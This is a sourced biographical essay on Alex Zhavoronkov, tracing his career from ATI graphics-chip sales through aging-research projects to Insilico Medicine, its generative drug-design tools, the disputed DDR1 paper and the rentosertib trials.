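# Alex Zhavoronkov: career from graphics-chip sales to Insilico Medicine

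## Education and work at ATI Technologies, 1979 to 2008

Alex Zhavoronkov is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with generative AI models, which learn from existing molecules and produce new ones. Its best-known product is rentosertib, a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Ross Russell (2026), in *Insilico Medicine*, calls it the first drug that generative AI designed for a target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) that AI had also discovered. In December 2025 Insilico listed its shares in Hong Kong and raised HK$2.277 billion. Before moving into drug research, Zhavoronkov trained in computing and business, and his earliest job recorded in a surviving document from the time was selling graphics chips.

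### From Riga to Queen's University

Zhavoronkov was born in Riga in 1979, when Latvia was part of the Soviet Union. His legal name is Aleksandrs Zavoronkovs, according to GEN's *Alex Zhavoronkov Aims to Take Over the Drug Development World with AI*, a 2023 trade-magazine profile that took the name from his Twitter account. He has told several interviewers that he wanted to work on aging from childhood. In proto.life's 2022 profile, *Alex Zhavoronkov*, he objects to a life in which people grow, build things up and then lose all of it. Religion did not resolve this for him, and he turned to science. In Nicola Bagalà's *Dr. Alex Zhavoronkov*, an interview from about 2017, he said more lightly that the characters in Star Wars and Star Trek had space travel and medical droids but still grew old and died. These accounts rest only on his own recollections, decades later.

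Zhavoronkov went to Canada and took degrees in computing and commerce at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. He gave proto.life several reasons for choosing computing over biology. As a teenager he had looked into diets, exercise, sleep and alternative medicine and concluded that none of them worked, and computer science seemed a better way to organize knowledge about aging. He also thought that technical training would let him move into any field later, including medicine. Finally, it would pay, and he wanted to fund his own laboratory because he thought academics who depend on grants have to follow what their funders already believe. Calum Chace's *A man on a mission*, a profile from about 2021, also describes his plan to make money first.

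Two other interviews fit this account less well. GEN places the decisive thought later, in the early 2000s, when he already had a well-paid job in information technology, followed aging research on the side and realized that the problem needed a computer scientist. In Lindus Health's *A Fireside Chat with Alex Zhavoronkov, founder of Insilico Medicine* (2022), he said that Eastern Europe offered few chances to do science during perestroika, the Soviet reforms of the late 1980s, then moved on to his graduate studies without mentioning Canada or the chip industry. A commerce degree is consistent with a plan to earn money first, but also with many other plans, and it is unclear how much of this one he had in mind at eighteen.

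He took the two degrees at the same time. According to Calum Chace, Zhavoronkov's tutors did not know this, the final-year workload was punishing, and he was also working with a friend on a startup that never launched. The *Corporate Governance* page on Insilico Medicine's investor site lists one bachelor's degree in commerce and one in science, from May and June 2001, while proto.life gives his majors as computer science and management of information systems. The two accounts are compatible if, as seems likely, he studied information systems for the commerce degree and computer science for the science degree.

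### ATI and its chips

After university, Zhavoronkov worked in the chip industry, first in Canada and then in Germany, and at some point joined ATI Technologies. Calum Chace incorrectly calls ATI a young company.

ATI was founded by K.Y. Ho, Benny Lau and Lee Lau, all recent immigrants to Canada. IT-blog's *Full ATI TimeLine 1984-2006* (2006) dates the founding to 1984, but ATI gave the year as 1985. In its 2005 financial year, the company had revenues of US$2.22 billion and more than 3,700 employees.

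ATI's main product was the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that draws images by doing many simple calculations at once. For every frame of a game on a screen of 1,280 by 1,024 dots, the computer has to work out the colour of about 1.3 million dots. A GPU works on many of them at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor is good at doing a few complicated tasks quickly. In PROHARDVER!'s *Behind the scenes with ATI*, the ATI chip architect Eric Demers confirmed that the company's R520 chip could in theory hold 512 threads, or separate strands of calculation, each with 32 small storage slots. When one thread has to wait for data from memory, the chip pauses it and works on another.

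ATI's customers were mostly people who played games. It launched the Radeon X1900 in January 2006 for "gaming and multimedia enthusiasts" (ATI, 2006), and computer makers such as Acer and Alienware adopted it. ATI and its main rival, Nvidia, competed for computer makers and distributors as well as on speed, and a sales manager at ATI had to keep those buyers when they grew nervous. In *Interview with Sapphire CEO K D Au* (Ross, 2006), the head of the largest firm building graphics cards around ATI's chips described a tough year with chips in short supply. After Nvidia marketed a batch of new products hard at the CeBIT trade fair, ATI put together a presentation of favourable press quotations to calm its distributors, which W1zzard shared with readers in *ATI's CeBIT Graphics Press Coverage Analysis*.

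These chips, which can colour a million dots in parallel, were later used to run and train neural networks because the arithmetic has the same structure. Each unit in a network takes numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. It then applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs needs a million multiplications, which the chip can do in parallel because none depends on another. Training means repeatedly running many examples through the network, measuring the error and adjusting every weight a little to reduce it.

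People at ATI were considering uses for graphics cards beyond drawing by 2006. In Guru3D's *Interview with Neal Robison from ATI* (2006), Robison imagined a computer with two ATI cards, one for the graphics and one for the physics of the game world. The breakthrough for neural networks came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on Nvidia gaming cards. Zhavoronkov's years at ATI were therefore not early work on AI, but they became useful for AI later, through people he knew. Calum Chace reports that he went on to explore deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, with Russian engineers and former colleagues from the GPU business.

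### The job in sales

The best evidence of what Zhavoronkov did at ATI is a press release that ATI (2006) issued in Moscow on 20 June 2006. K-Systems, a large Russian computer maker, had chosen ATI as the only supplier of graphics chips for its back-to-school IRBIS desktop computers. The release gives Zhavoronkov's title as "Director Sales, Russia and CIS, ATI Technologies (Europe), GmbH". The CIS is the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. A GmbH is a German limited company, which is consistent with his account of having moved to Germany. In his quotation, he praises K-Systems as a rising star of the Russian retail market and commends its affordable gaming machines.

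Later biographies are vaguer about his job at ATI and make it sound more important. Metabesity's *Alex Zhavoronkov, PhD*, written for a conference in 2021, and UNCTAD's *Mr. Alex Zhavoronkov*, written for a United Nations investment forum, both say he held "senior roles" there, in nearly identical sentences that probably come from one supplied text. *Alex Zhavoronkov, Ph.D*, a biography on a longevity-advocacy site, calls him "the director of ATI Technologies", which a reader could easily take to mean the head of the company or a member of its board, though the chief executive was David Orton. Zhavoronkov told Bagalà that he had gone into high-performance computing and reached a high-level position at ATI while still young.

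Calling him "senior" is defensible. He was 26 or 27 when the release came out, and in it an ATI vice president called the Russian market crucial. But on present evidence he was a regional sales director in a European subsidiary. Neither the release nor any of these profiles describes him designing chips or writing software for ATI. His computing degree makes some technical work possible, especially during his years in Canada, for which no comparable document has turned up.

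AMD, a maker of computer processors, bought ATI later in 2006. TechPowerUp reported that with the merger Pete Edinger, who ran ATI's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, left after eleven years and the president of AMD Europe took over. Zhavoronkov profited from the sale. According to Calum Chace, he had bought ATI stock and made enough money to take a few years off. proto.life mentions only "some money", and neither source gives a figure.

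### Studying while working

The fixed points for these years are few.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2001 | Bachelor's degrees in commerce and science, Queen's University | Insilico Medicine |
| 20 June 2006 | Sales director for Russia and the CIS at ATI | ATI |
| Later in 2006 | AMD buys ATI | Calum Chace |
| May 2007 | Master's degree in biotechnology, Johns Hopkins University | Insilico Medicine |
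| May 2008 | Starts at the Biogerontology Research Foundation | Insilico Medicine |
| October 2008 | PhD, Moscow State University | Insilico Medicine |

proto.life has him going back to school after three years in the chip industry. Three years from the summer of 2001 is 2004, and 2004 is also the year in which, according to *Alex Zhavoronkov, Ph.D*, he switched to aging research. The two accounts agree with each other, then, but the second also places his time at ATI before the switch, and that cannot be right if ATI still employed him in June 2006. The easiest way to reconcile them is to suppose that he began to study, or at least to read seriously about aging, around 2004 and kept his job. It is also possible that the three years cover only his time at ATI, after a spell at some other chip company.

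GEN gives a simpler account, in which he quit his job to enrol at Johns Hopkins. The dates barely allow this. He could have left ATI in the summer of 2006, started that autumn, already been a student when the sale went through (as Calum Chace describes him) and graduated the following May, but only by finishing a master's course in a single academic year. I think the job and the master's more likely overlapped, though no enrolment date is available to settle the question.

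He told proto.life that he chose Johns Hopkins because a laboratory there studied long-lived wasps, and he hoped its findings might apply to humans. His first project at the university was a database of aging research. He was entering both biogerontology, the study of the biology of aging, and bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse biological data such as gene activity.

The master's and the doctorate almost certainly overlapped. GEN puts the PhD after the master's, but Zhavoronkov told Lindus Health that he did the two in parallel, and proto.life also reports this. He received the degrees only seventeen months apart, and a full-time postgraduate course in Russia normally took three years at the time. A three-year course ending in October 2008 would have begun in the autumn of 2005, when he was probably still selling ATI's chips in Russia.

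### One doctorate with two names

Insilico Medicine says Zhavoronkov's PhD is in "physics and mathematics", Bagalà says it is in biophysics, and GEN uses both names in one article. The difference probably comes from the way Russian universities label their degrees. A Russian thesis is labelled with both the broad branch of science in which the university awards the degree, such as physical and mathematical sciences or biological sciences, and the speciality, which is the actual subject and has a code number.

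Other people's theses from Moscow State University pair the speciality of biophysics with a degree in physical and mathematical sciences. Mikhailyuk (2003) submitted a thesis on the molecular dynamics of proteins in the speciality "03.00.02 – biophysics" for the degree of candidate of physical and mathematical sciences, the Russian equivalent of a PhD. Sidorova (2022), in a thesis on self-organization in the evolution of biological systems, sought the higher degree of doctor with the same pairing. But not every biophysics thesis leads to a degree in that branch. A Russian thesis catalogue's page for *Sravnitelnoe izuchenie molekulyarnoi dinamiki i pronitsaemosti membrannykh struktur*, a study of cell membranes, lists related biophysics theses from 2006 to 2013. Most of their writers became candidates of physical and mathematical sciences, but one became a candidate of biological sciences.

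A candidate's degree in physical and mathematical sciences with a speciality in biophysics would explain both of Zhavoronkov's labels. His thesis record would show whether he holds that degree, but neither Insilico nor his interviewers give the thesis title or name his supervisor. When Moscow State awarded the degree, he had spent five months at the Biogerontology Research Foundation, a British charity that supports research on aging.

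## First projects in aging research, 2008 to 2014

### The Biogerontology Research Foundation

Zhavoronkov joined the board of the Biogerontology Research Foundation soon after it began. According to Companies House's *Biogerontology Research Foundation*, an entry in the UK company register, its first four directors were a biotechnology entrepreneur, a banker, an investor and an IT manager, who took up their posts on 20 March 2008. The foundation became a registered charity on 14 May, and Zhavoronkov became a director two days later. By 10 June 2010 the other four had left, and he was the only director for two weeks.

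The register lists his occupation as "Business Development". He also advised biotechnology firms during the six years before Insilico, according to proto.life. One of them was Sequenom, whose founder, Charles Cantor, had been principal scientist of the Human Genome Project and became Zhavoronkov's co-author.

The Charity Commission's *Biogerontology Research Foundation* page lists the charity's legal purposes as protecting the health of elderly people and educating the public in biogerontology. A profile on a longevity site, also titled *Biogerontology Research Foundation*, credits it with funding research, campaigning, hosting events and advising on policy. Its income was £50,000 in the year to February 2020 and £17,240 the year after. In the year to February 2025, it took in £1,160 and spent £1,140, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial History* page, so it can't be funding much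 research now. All these figures date from after Zhavoronkov's time at the foundation and don't show how much money it had while he was there.

He resigned as a director on 27 June 2018, and Insilico Medicine says his work at the charity ended that month. An undated biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page calls him "a director and trustee", which fits those ten years. However, the Live Forever Club's directory lists him as the charity's chief scientific officer, alongside publication counts from September 2020, and online biographies still called him its director in 2024. He may have kept a scientific title after leaving the board, but he was no longer a director. The Charity Commission's *Trustees* page now lists two people, Dmitrii Caminschii and Iain James Inkster. The charity remains registered and its reporting is up to date.

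### The International Aging Research Portfolio

The database that Zhavoronkov had begun at Johns Hopkins grew into the International Aging Research Portfolio, a public website for tracking research on aging from the first grant onwards. Zhavoronkov and Cantor (2011) explained in *Methods for Structuring Scientific Knowledge from Many Areas Related to Aging Research* that a scientist who searches only published papers, rather than grants, learns of a project years after it began and may never learn of one that failed. Funders could also use the grant records to check whether someone else was already paying for the same work.

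By 2011 the portfolio included grants from the US National Institutes of Health for 1991 to 2010, the European Commission for 2000 to 2010 and Canada's National Research Council for 2008 to 2010. It also included a copy of MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical abstracts, and linked many grants to the papers, patents and trials that followed. The American data covered twenty years and the Canadian data only three, so comparisons between countries needed some care.

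Sorting the projects was the hard part, because many bear on aging without mentioning it and many cancer studies have little to do with aging. Zhavoronkov and Cantor drew up a tree of categories with two main branches, the natural sciences and the behavioural and social sciences. They modelled the staffing on the Open Directory Project, a web directory that volunteers edited. Senior scientists supervised the broad categories and assigned the narrower ones to specialists or graduate students. For every category, these editors picked at least 50 projects that belonged in it and listed others that did not.

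A program then learned from those examples. It first turned each project into a list of numbers, one for each word in the examples, leaving out very common words. The standard formula for the weight of a word is

weight = f × log(N / n),

where f is how often the word occurs in the project's text, N is the number of projects in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a word occurs three times in an abstract. If only 100 of 10,000 projects use it, its weight is about 13.8 (with natural logarithms), but if 5,000 use it, the weight is only 2.1. Rare words therefore count for more. The program then scaled every list to the same length, so that long descriptions had no advantage.

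The program sorted projects with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of examples. A list of numbers w and a threshold b define the boundary. To classify a new project, represented by a list of numbers x, the program multiplied each entry of x by the matching entry of w and added the results. If the total exceeded b, the project went into the category. The program repeated this for each category against all the rest and compared the scores. An editor checked the outcome, and each approval or rejection became another example for the next round.

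A second method used a Hopfield network to find groups of words that tend to occur together. In this simple type of neural network, units that are often active at the same time develop stronger connections. Each unit stood for a word, so a tightly connected cluster suggested a category.

A separate team of editors classified several thousand projects by hand to test the sorting. Zhavoronkov and Cantor describe this test but give no accuracy figure, so it is hard to know how far to trust the automatic labels.

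The portfolio was still active in 2022, when Zhavoronkov showed proto.life how PandaOmics, Insilico's program for finding drug targets, used its documents. For colorectal cancer, there were 16,000 grants, 5,000 clinical trials and 100,000 publications. PandaOmics takes datasets from such studies, compares patients with people who don't have the disease, and ranks genes by how much their activity differs between the two groups. It also scores the text of the documents and counts the credible scientists working on each target. The 2011 paper described plans for something similar, a map of interacting genes with each point sized by the gene's number of projects and papers and its funding. Zhavoronkov also uses the portfolio to find promising subjects that receive little money.

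### NeuroG

NeuroG had much less to do with aging. It tried to work out from a person's brain signals which picture the person was imagining. Scientists from Moscow State University, the Institute of Higher Nervous Activity and other institutions started it as a non-profit project in mid-2009, according to a press release (NeuroG, 2011). They began with laboratory equipment and later adopted the Emotiv EPOC, a consumer headset that records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (EEG). In April 2011 they launched a website to build a large collection of recordings matched to images. Zhavoronkov's title was "director of technology".

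The published experiment had only seven subjects, all right-handed men aged 23 to 30 (Bobrov, Frolov and colleagues, 2011, *Brain-Computer Interface Based on Generation of Visual Images*). Zhavoronkov was the corresponding author and the last of the six authors listed, who also included Cantor. Alexander Frolov, the second author, is almost certainly the A. A. Frolov whose papers supplied the portfolio's word-clustering method.

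Each man chose one face and one house from ten photographs of each. He sat a metre from a screen and imagined the face, imagined the house or relaxed, depending on the marker shown. Each attempt to imagine a picture lasted 15 seconds, for a total of 90 seconds per picture in each session. The men did this on four consecutive days, wearing the Emotiv headset for the first three and a research-grade cap, the ActiCap, on the last. The markers for face and house swapped sides every day so that a program could not succeed just by detecting which side a man was attending to.

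The team compared two programs for reading the signals. The simpler one computed a covariance matrix for each mental state, a table of how strongly the signals at each pair of electrodes rise and fall together. It then computed the same kind of table, R, for one second of new signal and picked the state i with the smallest value of

ln det(Cᵢ) + tr(Cᵢ⁻¹R),

where Cᵢ is the stored table for that state, det is the determinant and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the signals follow a bell curve around zero, this is the state that makes the new second most probable. The more elaborate program did only slightly better.

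| Choice | Headset | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, house or rest | Emotiv EPOC | 33% | 48% on average |
| Face, house or rest | ActiCap | 33% | 54% on average, 68% for the best man |
| A picture or rest | ActiCap | 50% | 68–73% on average |
| Face or house | ActiCap | 50% | 62–64% on average |

The last row matters most, because telling a picture from rest may only mean detecting that someone is paying attention. Bobrov and colleagues ran the pairwise comparisons because the most useful signals were in the 8–12 Hz band at the back of the head, which changes with attention. They also checked whether the men's eye movements could explain the results. Removing the eye signals from the ActiCap recordings made no significant difference, but they could not run this check on the Emotiv, a consumer headset with no electrodes for recording eye movements.

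The percentages may also be too high because of how the team tested the program. They cut each recording into one-second pieces and randomly assigned 90% to training and 10% to testing. Neighbouring seconds of the same 15-second attempt could end up in both sets, so the program could do well by recognizing the moment rather than the picture. Even if the percentages are accurate, the ActiCap conveyed about 10 bits a minute on average. Bobrov and colleagues call their results comparable to those of interfaces that read imagined movements, but the one they cite averaged 23 bits a minute.

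Zhavoronkov and Bakhnyan had applied for a patent in their own names on 21 June 2010, a year before the paper came out. *Systems and methods for communicating with a computer using brain activity patterns* (Zavoronkovs and Bakhnyan, 2013) describes a device with sensors that capture patterns of brain activity so that a person can communicate with a computer. The US patent office granted the patent on 14 May 2013. It gives Zhavoronkov's surname as Zavoronkovs, and is better evidence for his legal name than his Twitter account.

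His co-inventor, Mikhail Bakhnyan, also worked on the experiment. Bakhnyan's affiliation in the paper is the physics department of Moscow State University. A manager of the same name spoke for K-Systems in ATI's 2006 press release. They may be the same man, which would mean Zhavoronkov brought a former customer into the project, but neither the paper nor the patent mentions K-Systems.

The Lifeboat Foundation's biography describes NeuroG as a project to help elderly people with dementia. This was at most an aim, since the press release mentions age-related diseases alongside psychology and social networks, and the oldest man in the experiment was 30. The Live Forever Club's entry lists NeuroG as one of Zhavoronkov's former employers.

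### Posts in Moscow

Zhavoronkov also held research and teaching posts in Moscow, but their exact dates are uncertain. He gave the Russian State Medical University as an address on both 2011 papers. By March 2016 he seems to have been at the Rogachev centre, a Moscow institute for children's blood diseases and cancer. *Developing criteria for evaluation of geroprotectors as a key stage toward translation* (Moskalev, Chernyagina and colleagues, 2016), a paper he co-wrote on how to judge substances that might slow aging, lists the centre directly before the Biogerontology Research Foundation, where his affiliations would fall in the order of authors. He was also an adjunct professor at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in the mid-2010s.

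### The Ageless Generation

In 2013 Zhavoronkov published *The Ageless Generation*, a popular book about how longer healthy lives would affect the economy. It starts from the premise that rich countries have promised their old people more than they can pay. *Forthcoming Book*, a notice on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, summarizes the danger as pensions, Medicare and Social Security that cannot go on indefinitely and that no group in society is willing to change. In the summary by his publisher, Macmillan, Zhavoronkov's solution is new medical treatments that would let people keep working and paying into the economy instead of drawing pensions and needing costly care, with the extra workers and consumers setting off a global boom.

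Simple arithmetic shows why this could work. When today's workers fund today's pensions, the share of wages they must contribute is the pension, as a fraction of the average wage, times the number of pensioners per worker. Suppose that in a stable population everyone works from 20 to 65, dies at 80 and receives half the average wage as a pension. There are 15 years of retirement for 45 years of work, so the contribution is 16.7% of wages. If people live to 90 and still retire at 65, it rises to 27.8%. If they retire at 75 instead, it is 13.6%, below the original 16.7%, even though everyone still gets 15 years of retirement.

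All of the gain in this example comes from the later retirement age. Longer life alone makes the problem worse, so the argument holds only if treatments keep people fit for work, employers hire them and voters accept the change.

According to *Hopeful Science, Doubtful Economics* (2013), a blog review, Zhavoronkov wants governments to spend more on biomedical research while rolling back Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people. The reviewer found the premise interesting but doubted the economics and the case for cutting support. The objection is serious because governments would be cutting pensions without knowing when the treatments will arrive. If they come late, people who are too frail to work lose income in the meantime. Raising the retirement age only as health improves would avoid most of that risk, but it would save less money in the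 near term, when Zhavoronkov thinks the danger is greatest.

Another reviewer objected on environmental grounds. *The Ageless Generation* addresses the fear of overpopulation, citing older warnings such as Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. *Getting Old Beats the Alternative* (2013) disputes the book's answer to that fear. The reviewer wrote the piece to defend an earlier review after other readers complained that it had misrepresented Zhavoronkov's science. *The Ageless Generation* later came out in Japanese, Chinese and Polish.

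## Founding Insilico Medicine and taking it public

Zhavoronkov founded Insilico Medicine in 2014, the year after *The Ageless Generation*, to look for the kind of treatments that the book's argument depends on. Where the company started is less clear, but it was probably a scattered team that took an American address. *Top Cancer Genomics Expert Joins New Lifespan Extension Start-up as COO* (Insilico Medicine, 2014), a press release of 9 April, describes the company as "Baltimore-based". But Insilico Medicine (2014) did not announce its Baltimore office, in a business incubator on Johns Hopkins University's Eastern campus, until 20 May. GenomeWeb, a trade news site, had reported in March that the company was opening a US office, which implies that it already existed somewhere else. The April release fits this, since the press contact had a British telephone number and the main technology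 came from Hong Kong. By 2016 Insilico also had research staff in Belgium and Russia.

The April release announced Insilico Medicine's first chief operating officer, Qingsong Zhu, who had spent seven years as a researcher at the Johns Hopkins cancer centre. Later that year the company recruited "the former head of the Human Genome Project", almost certainly Charles Cantor, to chair its scientific advisory board. Some accounts describe Alex Aliper as a co-founder, while others name only Zhavoronkov. The company now lists Aliper as its president.

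### Analysing gene activity

The company's first business was predicting which existing drugs would work, using data on gene activity. It held an exclusive licence to drug discoveries made with OncoFINDER, a program owned by the Hong Kong firm Pathway Pharmaceuticals. Programs of this kind compare a patient's tumour with healthy tissue and score each pathway, a chain of proteins that passes a signal through the cell. In its simplest form the score is

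r₁ log c₁ + r₂ log c₂ + … + rₙ log cₙ,

where c is a gene's activity in the tumour divided by its activity in healthy tissue, and r is +1 if the gene switches the pathway on and −1 if it holds the pathway back. A gene that promotes the signal and is ten times too active adds 1 to the score (with logarithms to base ten). So does a gene that blocks the signal and has fallen to a tenth of its normal activity. A high total suggests trying a drug that blocks the pathway.

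Insilico extended the method from cancer to aging. In principle, this only requires comparing old tissue with young tissue, instead of a tumour with healthy tissue, and then looking for drugs that move the scores back toward those of young tissue. The results are much harder to check because aging takes decades, while a tumour shrinks or grows within months.

Insilico's early funding came from investors interested in longevity and investors near its Baltimore office. By mid-2017 the company had raised about $8 million from investors including Deep Knowledge Ventures, the Johns Hopkins student fund A-Level Capital, and the British investor Jim Mellon with his company Juvenescence.

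### The turn to generative AI

In May 2016 Zhu credited deep learning with turning Insilico from a service provider for drug companies into a drug discovery company. The company had almost a thousand compounds with predicted effects and toxicity, according to Insilico Medicine's *ETC Baltimore Company Makes Major Advances in Artificial Intellegence for Drug Discovery* (2016). It had not yet made its first partnership deals.

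In Lab Manager's *Novel Molecules Designed by Artificial Intelligence in 21 Days* (2019), Zhavoronkov dated Insilico's separate work on designing new molecules to 2015. According to *From Paper to Industrial-scale Platform*, the company's own account from about 2022, one of its first papers on the subject was still in review in 2016 when Alán Aspuru-Guzik's group at Harvard released a similar idea and got most of the attention. Aspuru-Guzik later became a collaborator and an adviser to the company.

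The method Insilico developed in these years uses two main programs. PandaOmics, which draws on the grant and publication data described earlier, ranks possible targets for a disease. Chemistry42, which Insilico released in 2020, designs molecules to act on the chosen target. The user sets the goal and the properties the molecule should have, and many generative models propose structures. Other programs score each structure for potency, safety, stability in the body and how easily a chemist could make it. The generative models then use the scores to propose structures more like the best ones, and the cycle repeats for 2 to 72 hours. Chemists pick a few results to make and test.

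### The DDR1 paper and its critics

Insilico's best-known demonstration came before Chemistry42 and used a single model, GENTRL. In 2018 WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contract research company, challenged Insilico to design molecules that WuXi could make and test in record time. WuXi chose the target, DDR1, a kinase involved in fibrosis (scarring). Kinases are proteins that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group.

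Zhavoronkov and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning enables rapid identification of potent DDR1 kinase inhibitors*, describe how GENTRL worked. It first learned to compress any molecule into a list of 50 numbers and to rebuild the molecule from that list. Training raised the average value of

log p(x | z) + log p(y | z) − log [q(z | x) / p(z | y)],

where x is a molecule, z is its list of numbers and y is whatever chemists know about its properties. The first term is high when the model can rebuild the molecule from the list, and the second when it can read the properties off the list. The last term is a penalty for placing the molecule away from others with the same properties, with q the model's placement and p(z | y) the region where such molecules usually lie.

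Once similar molecules lay close together, the model could search the space between them. It was rewarded for structures that resembled recently patented compounds, looked like kinase inhibitors rather than other drugs, and looked like DDR1 inhibitors rather than other kinase inhibitors.

GENTRL produced 30,000 structures. The team filtered them automatically, randomly picked 40 that covered the remaining range, and chose six that seemed practical to make. They had the six designs by day 23, the finished compounds by day 35 and the test results by day 46, so the "21 days" in the paper's abstract covers only design.

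Two of the six strongly inhibited DDR1, two did so more weakly and two had no effect. The best halved the protein's activity at a concentration of only 10 nanomolar, and it also worked in cells. In a later test in mice, half of it had left the blood after about 3.5 hours. Lab Manager ran the company's release under a headline describing the molecules as "validated in mice", but the mouse experiment measured only how long the compound lasted in the body, not whether it treats fibrosis.

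Pat Walters and Mark Murcko objected that this best molecule was not very new. Walters worked through the comparison in a public notebook, *Dissecting the Hype With Cheminformatics*. He turned each molecule into a list of structural features and compared it with about 3,100 existing drugs using the Tanimoto score,

similarity = c / (a + b − c),

where a and b are the numbers of features in the two molecules and c is the number they share. The closest match was ponatinib, a marketed drug developed against a different kinase, BCR-ABL. A second method, which looks for the largest piece of structure that two molecules have in common, gave the same answer. Ponatinib also inhibits DDR1, at 9 nanomolar, and chemists had published a detailed study of its relatives against DDR1 in 2013. Walters concluded that the new compound's potency and behaviour in the body were no great surprise.

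Walters and Murcko (2020) made their case in *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry*, published in the same journal as the original paper. Both had ties to a competitor, Relay Therapeutics, where Walters worked and Murcko sat on the board. Zhavoronkov and Aspuru-Guzik (2020) responded in the same journal with *Reply to 'Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry'*. In its later account, Insilico argues that a small budget favours molecules that are cheap to make, and that the compound was new enough to patent even if it resembled ponatinib.

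That defence does not address the main criticism. A modified version of a known drug can be patentable without being much of a discovery, and the team had trained GENTRL on known DDR1 inhibitors, so a similar molecule was a likely result. The paper is good evidence that software and a contract laboratory can get from a target to an active molecule in under seven weeks, but weak evidence that the software can find chemistry a specialist would have missed.

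According to the paper, Zhavoronkov, Yan Ivanenkov and Aliper led the project, planned the experiments and wrote the text, while Daniil Polykovskiy and six others built GENTRL. Nvidia, ATI's old rival, provided early access to graphics hardware, according to the acknowledgements.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a harder test of the approach because both the target and the molecule were new. According to the law firm Steptoe, which examined the drug's patents, PandaOmics ranked a kinase called TNIK first when Insilico used it to look for kinases to target in fibrosis. Insilico's scientists chose the site on TNIK where a drug should bind, and Chemistry42 ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules for it. The scientists also set the program to favour molecules with a water-repelling part that would fill a deep pocket in the protein. The program produced varied candidates, and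 people had to decide which to make. Both patents name only human inventors. It is fair to call the drug "AI-designed" if the term allows for these human choices.

How long the project took depends on the endpoint. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) gives roughly 18 months from finding the target to naming a candidate for further testing. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's account of the later trial, gives 30 months from the start of the project to the first tests in people. But in *Application Proof*, Insilico's draft prospectus of May 2025, the 18 months extend to human trials. The prospectus figure is probably a mistake, since the paper and the company's other accounts agree with each other.

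New drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety and dose, usually in healthy people. Phase 2 tests the drug in a modest number of patients. Phase 3 tests whether it works in a larger group, usually to support an application for regulatory approval.

| Phase | People | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 healthy volunteers | – | Complete |
| 2a, China | 71 patients | 12 weeks | Published June 2025 |
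| 3, China | 320 patients planned | 52 weeks | First patient dosed September 2026 |

Xu Zuojun of Peking Union Medical College Hospital led the phase 2a trial, which ran at 21 sites, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. Patients, in groups of about 18, received a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. They could keep taking their usual medicines. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and tolerable, with rare side effects that included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

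The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease advances. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports an average gain of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group. The placebo group lost 20.3 mL, according to the review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, which also notes lower blood levels of proteins linked to scarring. Existing drugs slow the decline without reversing it, so a gain would be important if it held up.

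The groups are too small to establish that. Suppose that the change in lung capacity varies between patients with a standard deviation of 200 mL. The difference between two groups of 18 then has a standard error of

200 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 67 mL.

The difference of 119 mL is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than the 1.96 that researchers usually require for statistical significance. It also comes from the best of three doses, and picking the best result tends to overstate a drug's effect, although the trend across doses is some evidence that the drug works. The trial was mainly a test of safety.

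The phase 3 trial should settle much of this. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes a placebo-controlled trial at 47 centres in China in which neither doctors nor patients know who receives the drug. The main measure is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity. If half the patients receive the drug, the standard error in the example above drops to about 22 mL. Even a good result may not bring large sales, because the two established drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper. An expert interviewed by Drug Discovery News thought those two would be hard to displace.

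### The aging-clock results

In September 2026 Insilico published a second analysis of the phase 2a trial, this time asking whether the drug had made patients biologically younger. It used aging clocks, models that estimate a person's age from measurements of the body. To build one from blood proteins, researchers take samples from many people of known age and fit a formula such as

predicted age = b₀ + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + bₙpₙ,

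where each p is the level of a protein and each b is a weight chosen to make the predictions as accurate as possible. If the formula gives 68 for a person of 65, the person's blood looks three years older than expected.

The study appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* on 7 September, according to O'Sullivan's *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (2026). Treated patients' blood looked younger on all six biological age clocks. Vincent's *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'* (2026) puts the fall in predicted age at roughly three years on average and up to six on one measure. Actu Alt Plus' *Rentosertib et âge biologique* (2026) reports a different comparison, in which blood from patients in one arm of the trial looked up to 3.46 years younger than their actual age.

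Agreement among six clocks makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one formula, but it is not the same as six trials, because all the clocks used blood from the same few dozen patients over the same twelve weeks. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) identifies a more basic problem, which is separating an effect on aging from treatment of the disease. Lung fibrosis changes blood proteins, and some of those changes resemble aging. A drug that only relieved the fibrosis could therefore lower these patients' predicted age and do nothing for a healthy person.

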